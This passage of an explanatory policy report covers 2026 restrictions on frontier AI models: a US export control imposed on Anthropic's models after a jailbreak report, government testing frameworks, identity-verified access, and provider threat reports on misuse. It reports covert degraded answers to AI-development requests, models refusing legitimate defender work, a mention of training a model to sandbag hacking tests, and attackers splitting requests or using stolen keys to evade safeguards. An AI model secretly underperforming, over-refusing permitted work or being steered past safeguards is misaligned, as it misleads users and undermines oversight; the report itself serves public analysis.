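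Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about military uses of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls in a post about having thrown the company out of his building. Sacks denied any connection, and a US official told the Financial Times that a patch could end the standoff. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which fits Sacks's account but doesn't rule out hostility as one reason for using such a drastic measure.

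### Can a government export-control a chatbot?

Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, such as weapons, chips or technical drawings. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. The law treats this as sending the technology to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

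In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal basis plausible but unclear, because it depends on what the government thought Anthropic was exporting.

A control would most easily apply to model weights, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights alone would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

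The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. The jailbreak is important to this argument because a complete ban is easier to defend as a precaution if Anthropic's filters can fail. If the filters reliably block those answers, foreign users never receive anything controlled, and there is little reason to ban them from the whole model. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

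The last and broadest theory is that using the model at all counts as receiving an export. The Harvard essay calls this "a considerable stretch". Users get answers without seeing the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the deemed-export rule still excludes software in the form that computers run.

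Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His ban was broader, covering foreign nationals of every country, including those with no connection to military intelligence.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, arguing that access to a hosted model isn't a release of technology. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide that question.

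### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. The first breakthrough came on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

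The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By then, officials had evidently accepted that some foreign nationals could use the model safely if they worked for an organisation the government trusted.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because it had a small number of known users and the government could approve a list of them. The government couldn't do that for Fable 5, which Anthropic wanted to sell to anyone, so its return depended much more on its safeguards.

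On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He referred to the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, meaning the risk that an exported product will reach someone who shouldn't have it (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners and some of its American ones.

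The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic could stop the technique only by wrongly refusing more ordinary coding work, which partly supports Moussouris's warning. In July, Moussouris was still complaining that defenders were being slowed down.

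The classifier may have done little to keep attackers from finding the flaws described in Amazon's paper, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The classifier is more valuable if Amazon's technique would also have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve, a possibility that Anthropic's published comparisons don't rule out.

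### What Anthropic promised the government

Alongside the new classifier, Anthropic made several commitments about future models:

- It will give US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work with the testers.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently.
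- It will set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for all the leading AI companies.

The promise to share safeguards addresses the most obvious failure in June, when officials and Anthropic argued about a jailbreak without an agreed way to test it. If both could have run the technique on harder code, they might have settled within days whether it was dangerous. The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with its partners at the same time should also help them describe what they find.

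The commitments are loosely worded, however. Anthropic doesn't say how many days of early access it will give or how quickly it will report a jailbreak. It did say that such rules should eventually become law and apply equally to its competitors.

The order may also have made companies less willing to cooperate. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would work with the government if it thought officials would act drastically on inaccurate tests. Anyone who finds a jailbreak in a partner's model could also hesitate to report it, since they now know that a private warning can take the product away from all its customers. Anthropic chose closer cooperation, but it had two models offline at the time and was preparing to go public, so other companies might choose differently.

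### The executive order

President Trump had set out a different approach ten days before Lutnick's letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models.

The process begins with classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Previously, companies chose the members of their trusted access programmes themselves.

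The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the framework, even though the biological risk might be worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security.

Trump's order states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing new models. Lutnick's later letter imposed a licence requirement without strictly contradicting the order, because the clause limits only what that section authorises, and Lutnick relied on export law. Still, a company that read the order on June 2 would hardly have expected to need a licence on June 12.

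### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI dealt with the new arrangements next, when it announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had planned a public launch, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach wider release. Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

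OpenAI said it held a limited preview of GPT-5.6 because the government requested it after seeing the company's plans and the model's capabilities. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the model before its July release, but no jailbreak appears to have prompted the request.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story, reports that the administration soon went further. Two people familiar with the matter said it was now deciding which companies and other organisations could have early access to the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases.

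Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing. He made this argument in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* in August, and again for the legal publication Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In his view, the government now sets the standard that a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step creates a licensing system, but together the steps work like one, and Congress never authorised it.

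Some conservatives reached a similar conclusion earlier. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order had really created an involuntary approval system and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

The best objection to calling this licensing is that OpenAI agreed to the government's request. An ordinary licensing system makes it illegal to release a product without permission, and no published rule does this for AI models. Companies routinely accept requests from governments they want to keep as customers, and that doesn't by itself make the requests licensing requirements.

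Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Kessler gave part of the answer in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI already had good reason to take such a threat seriously after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner's description therefore seems fair for the few companies whose models might cross the threshold, although the evidence for it is one company that the government compelled and another that complied with a request.

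Conner mainly objects to how the government uses this power. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require public disclosure, allow companies to challenge a restriction in court, and consider giving itself the right to overrule one. He warns that without such limits, a president could favour an ally's company or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

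Amodei takes a similar position. Days before the order, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Democratic Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear and consistent rules.

### A framework the public can't read

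The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

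The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government gave it 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they disclosed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined in early November to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

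The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. It has less reason to hide the procedure, such as who makes each decision, how long they have and how a company can object. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect UK AISI, which didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, though nothing public connects that decision to the framework.

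The secrecy also makes it hard to predict how the government would respond to another jailbreak. In June, CNAS recommended that officials match their response to each jailbreak's severity. They might ask for a fix in a mild case, require identity checks in a more serious one, and cut off public access only in the worst. The unpublished framework may contain a procedure like this, but a researcher deciding whether to report a jailbreak can't check.

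## Why restrict access when the jailbreak itself can be patched?

A provider can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, not those that are undiscovered or kept secret by their finders. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but the institute still expected to find similar ones. Patching a reported jailbreak also takes time. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can use a jailbreak in the meantime or look for new ones.

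Suppose one in 100,000 users would find a serious jailbreak within a month of a model's launch. About 100 of ten million users would find one, but the chance that anyone in a group of 1,000 vetted users would is only about 1%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same argument, describing access restrictions as limiting the "surface area" of powerful models that attackers can reach.

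This argument works only if the restriction keeps people away from the capability altogether. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so someone who completely jailbroke Fable 5 could get Mythos-level help without applying to any programme. Vetting would still help indirectly, because if security professionals can get help through the vetted programme, the provider can make the public model's filters stricter without obstructing as much of their work.

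### Information that a filter lacks

Patching a jailbreak does not show a provider who is using the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about how human antibodies recognise viruses, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus that antibodies miss. Safety systems rely on clues in the conversation, but a user can invent an employer or a laboratory more easily than they can fake an identity document or a biosafety certificate.

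Wybitul proposes that models refuse ambiguous requests by default and open each category of knowledge to people with suitable credentials. A commercial identity check costing less than $2 per user might be enough for moderately risky material. Users might need a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens to access the riskiest material.

Jailbreaks would still matter under this scheme, because a classifier has to identify an answer's category before the system can check credentials. Someone who fools the classifier also avoids the credential check.

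Wybitul's scheme is more effective against people who need no jailbreak. If someone splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions, the model may answer each one without a jailbreak that engineers could patch. Under the scheme, that person would need credentials. But honest users would also have to prove who they are to get answers that they can now get without doing so. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and considers this worthwhile in pathogen biology but not necessarily in other fields.

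In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described schemes of this kind as "currently hypothetical". OpenAI had one running by February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI admits that restrictions had made work harder for people acting in good faith, and offers identity checks to reduce that burden.

A user's identity doesn't reliably show their intent, however, since a qualified virologist can have bad intentions and an honest amateur may have no credentials. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents the refusal test that SecureBio now repeats, lists shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to verified access. Its categories would let a provider still restrict help with the most dangerous pathogens, even for verified researchers.

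### Accounts that lead to a person

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) makes a more modest case for identity checks. It argues that several passports and a verified bank relationship make a false identity harder to build and mean someone can be held accountable if something goes wrong, though they don't make a person "morally more trustworthy".

Someone banned under a verified identity has to borrow, buy or forge another one to open a new account, and investigators have a name to start from. A patch alone leaves the attacker free to try a different wording the next day.

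The deterrent is weakest against people the law can't reach, such as a foreign intelligence service with a supply of stolen identities. It also depends on keeping records, because a verified name is of little use if nobody can connect it to what that person asked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company's more permissive models may come with limits on "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't store a customer's data. OpenAI is particularly cautious about developers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

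### What verification buys in an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider receives 1,000,000 dual-use requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its normal filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000. A tighter setting catches 99% but wrongly flags 15%.

The provider can also verify users. Verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and 2% of the malicious ones. The provider can exempt them from filtering, or give them the normal filter and everyone else the tight one.

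| Policy | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal filter for everyone | 50 | 49,950 |
| Tight filter for everyone | 10 | 149,850 |
| Tight filter, with verified users exempt | About 30 | 29,970 |
| Tight filter, with the normal filter for verified users | About 11 | 69,930 |

When verified users are exempt, all 20 of their malicious requests get through, and the tight filter misses about 10 of the remaining 980. Both kinds of error are about 40% lower than with the normal filter for everyone. The provider couldn't reduce both just by moving the filter's threshold.

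Verification also has drawbacks. It lets through three times as many malicious requests as applying the tight filter to everyone would, and two-thirds of those requests come from accounts the provider approved. The provider also blocks 15% of requests from honest users without verification, up from 5% under the normal filter.

The benefit of exempting verified users depends heavily on how few attackers get verified. If they send a share *m* of the malicious requests, the number missed is:

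1,000*m* + 10(1 − *m*) = 10 + 990*m*

This exceeds 50 once *m* passes about 4%. If attackers sent more than about one in 25 malicious requests from stolen, borrowed or dishonestly obtained accounts, the provider would miss more malicious requests than it did with the normal filter for everyone. At 10%, it would miss 109.

Keeping the normal filter on verified accounts makes the system much less fragile. Even if 10% of malicious requests came from those accounts, the provider would miss only about 14 in total. OpenAI's trusted access programmes are closer to this version, since members are still monitored and can't get the highest-risk help. Anthropic loosened restrictions further for vetted partners using Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, classifiers monitored their use but didn't block their requests.

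None of these policies replaces a patch. Suppose 500 of the malicious requests from unverified users contain a jailbreak that always defeats the tight filter. The provider then misses more than 500 malicious requests whether or not it exempts verified users.

### Restrictions that outsiders can see

Governments and customers can't easily tell whether a patch works, because they would need to know the jailbreak technique and try variations on it. A list of approved users is much easier for them to check, which is partly why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5.

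Visible action doesn't always improve security, though. If Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the classifier that blocks it was useful mainly for helping to persuade the government to lift its controls.

Customers have mostly pushed for fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less often, after some security partners found that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use requests. OpenAI limited the new version to the highest tier of its trusted access programme, so the people who passed the identity check got wider access.

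### Capability came before the jailbreaks

Companies also restrict models before anyone has reported a jailbreak for them to patch. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic made an early version available to its own staff on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic comparison of two models' ability to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

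On April 7, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't put the model on general sale because of its "large increase in capabilities", especially in cybersecurity. The public had never been able to use the model, so there was no public jailbreak to respond to.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was therefore using its own judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to predict when it will restrict another model.

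In the same document, Anthropic said that for later models with strong hacking abilities, it planned to block the general public from prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, from high-risk dual-use requests. Fable 5's filters followed that plan. Anthropic had settled the filters' basic purpose two months before Amazon's researchers found a way past them. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

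OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. Both requirements apply whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak.

OpenAI's actions broadly fit the rule. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable hacking model. It also limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities after rating the model Critical.

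Capability alone doesn't determine how a company restricts access. In April, a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts the two approaches and argues that closed access can reduce misuse but makes the benefit to defenders depend on the vendor's private decisions. The companies were restricting different models, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from policy rather than capability.

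Capability and jailbreaks are also more closely linked than the dates suggest. If no one could get past a model's safeguards, even a very dangerous model might be safe to sell. Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before it could offer models like Mythos Preview widely. Under its framework, OpenAI likewise considers how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place. Both companies therefore took the possibility of future jailbreaks into account, even though no particular jailbreak had prompted them to act.

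### Scarce computing power and publicity

Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to limit Mythos Preview. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said the model would have to become much more efficient before any general release, according to The Information. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that demand for Claude had stretched its infrastructure. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics wondered whether the company couldn't serve more customers. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

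The leaked draft is good evidence that cost would have delayed a general release anyway. But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work, since it could have raised the price or capped each customer's use instead.

The June release is a better test of whether scarce computing power explains the restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, which presumably costs about the same to run. Scarce computing power may have affected when the public got a Mythos-class model, but it can't easily explain why Anthropic restricted only one of the two.

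Publicity is another possible motive. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified in this case. He pointed to the maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who had recently gone from receiving poor AI-written security reports to receiving many good ones. Their experience supports the claim that AI models had become much better at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview needed tighter limits than its rivals.

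### The hidden limits on AI developers

User protest had a clear effect in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would give weaker help with requests related to building the most advanced AI models. Users wouldn't be told when this happened, although they were told when the model's filters for hacking or biology blocked something. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

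Researchers and developers objected within hours of the June 9 launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

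Anthropic apologised and, by June 11, had told developers that it would make the limits visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained why it had hidden them. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its weaknesses, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust. Invisible safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, which let the company launch sooner.

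This reasoning partly holds for jailbreaks. Attackers who get a poor answer instead of a refusal may not realise that a safeguard caused it, so they are less likely to try another wording. But honest researchers don't realise it either, and could waste days on bad advice or draw false conclusions about what the model can do.

After the change, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. The protest led Anthropic to enforce the restriction more openly, but the restriction still covered the same kind of work, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely.

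Critics could reasonably suspect a commercial motive because the limits applied to work that could produce rival models, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Anthropic defended the safeguards as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Anthropic could benefit commercially from the limits, but the public evidence doesn't show that this was why it introduced them.

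### Which cause explains which change

The table gives the explanation that the public record best supports for each of the main changes in 2026.

| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber | Capability, and refusals of legitimate work |
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Capability, with computing costs a possible factor |
| April | OpenAI adds access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber | Capability and customer complaints |
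| June | Anthropic makes its limits on AI developers visible | User protest |
| June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order that followed a jailbreak report |
| June | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | A government request based partly on capability |
| July | Anthropic adds a classifier to Fable 5 | The same jailbreak report, under government pressure |
| September | OpenAI limits Astra's advanced hacking abilities | Capability |

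In the record, only one of these access changes is linked to a particular jailbreak, and in that case a government order came after the report and before the withdrawal. The July classifier changed what Fable 5 would answer but left access to the model unchanged.

The public record may understate how much jailbreaks influence access decisions, because providers choose which reasons to publish. A company looks better saying that its model is too capable for general release than admitting that testers keep getting past its safeguards. For example, when OpenAI announced tighter limits on high-risk countries and organisations in July, it did not name a specific trigger, although UK AISI had recently jailbroken GPT-5.6.

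## Do access restrictions reduce misuse, and who bears the cost?

Access restrictions have pushed some attackers onto weaker models and delayed others, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they reduce the total amount of misuse. Most of that evidence comes from threat reports, in which providers describe people they have caught.

### What providers have caught

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but this group had the highest average risk scores.

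Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Attackers mostly hid what they were doing or split it into pieces that looked harmless, and few cases resembled the universal jailbreaks that testers look for. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spyware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over many small sessions. A weapons cell in Yemen used similar tactics to get help with guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many, but not all, of its requests, and the cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

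In the case most like a jailbreak search, an AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few techniques that worked in a much larger campaign.

Other misuse needed no jailbreak. A company in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a filter that checked one exchange at a time was unlikely to detect the fraud.

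Blocking a request can also expose a larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange related to someone's request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators followed up and found a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

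### What the bans achieved

Anthropic banned the accounts behind that platform and worked with partners to take down its network. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies that didn't store their data.

The classifier had a more lasting effect than the ban. Because Claude kept refusing sensitive biology questions, the operator changed the platform to send those questions to more permissive models from other companies. This kept some of the riskiest requests away from Claude, but the scientists could still get answers.

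Large operations can prepare for bans. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

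Some bans seem to have come early enough to help. One network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic removed the account behind it before the network had built a real audience. But Anthropic reports that most of the influence campaigns it finds attract little genuine attention, so this one might have failed without the ban.

The weapons cell in Yemen lost access to Claude, which it had been using in place of human software engineers, but it had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude.

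### What threat reports can't show

Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, so they can't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches.

Trends in the number or severity of bans are also hard to interpret. In the study of 832 accounts, the share that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

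A provider also sees only how its own models are used. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the most capable attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched.

Apart from one case of copying by a rival developer, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months covered, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models that were good enough. The report would also omit any jailbreak that triggered no alarms.

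### Moving to a less protected model

The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) provides the clearest example of displacement. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards weaker.

Restrictions can still help if the model users switch to is less capable. In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and later the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have.

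If a restriction blocks 100 attackers and 70 of them switch to another model that is half as useful to them, the restriction removes 65% of the help they would have received. If the other model is just as useful, the restriction removes only 30%. The benefit therefore depends partly on other companies' safeguards, which FAR.AI found to be very uneven.

### Stolen and resold accounts

An attacker who steals an account can avoid identity checks because the provider has already verified the account's owner. Thieves often search public code and apps for API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, that customers have accidentally left there. The owner pays for the attacker's computing, and the attack appears to come from the owner.

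One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and breaking into at least 14. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from a breach of Anthropic itself.

Providers can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a key, but the hacktivist mixed malicious requests with the owner's normal traffic. Stricter checks on new accounts would not have stopped this and could make existing accounts more valuable to steal.

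### Open-weight models are a few months behind

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models trail closed models, whose weights the company keeps, by 4 to 7 months in hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

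| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also treats this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks to draw on. AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try special ways of improving their performance.

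Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In an evaluation cited by a Lawfare article, the open model Kimi 2.5 was worse than the leading closed models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are among the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict most. The article takes the progress of open models as a sign that "the genie is out of the bottle", but that description fits many routine hacking tasks better than it fits these abilities.

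By November 2026, attackers were making heavy use of the alternatives. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency blamed freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave the typical attacker no new capability.

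The NCSC's warning fits the idea that restrictions on hosted models push attackers elsewhere, but doesn't prove it. Open models were improving anyway, so the increase might have happened without any restrictions. The warning does show that limiting the best hosted models can't prevent a large amount of ordinary hacking.

### What is a delay of a few months worth?

If an open-weight model will offer the same capability in five months, restricting a hosted model can keep that capability from most attackers for about five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open model would appear between August and November. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

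The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix their software. Suppose a vetted company uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw on the first day. The software's maker takes one month to fix it, and most customers take another two months to install the update. If attackers get a similar model after four months, most customers will have updated a month earlier. A hospital that installs updates only twice a year may still be exposed.

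Software makers seem to be using the time to fix vulnerabilities. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of them in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting vulnerabilities.

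But the attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later used familiar weaknesses, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A head start helps with flaws that only the best models can find, but it does much less for an organisation that has ignored an available update for two years.

Restrictions might also make the delay longer. Anthropic says Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, collected Claude's reasoning to train its own models. Anthropic also says it has seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If open-weight developers learn partly by copying hosted models, restricting access to the strongest ones could slow these developers down. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with them. AISI's comparison can't test the argument because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all on general sale.

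If providers restricted every new model at first, vetted defenders would also get each one several months before attackers did. This head start would help less once the previous model was good enough for most crimes, which the NCSC's warning suggests may already be true.

### Programmers and defenders

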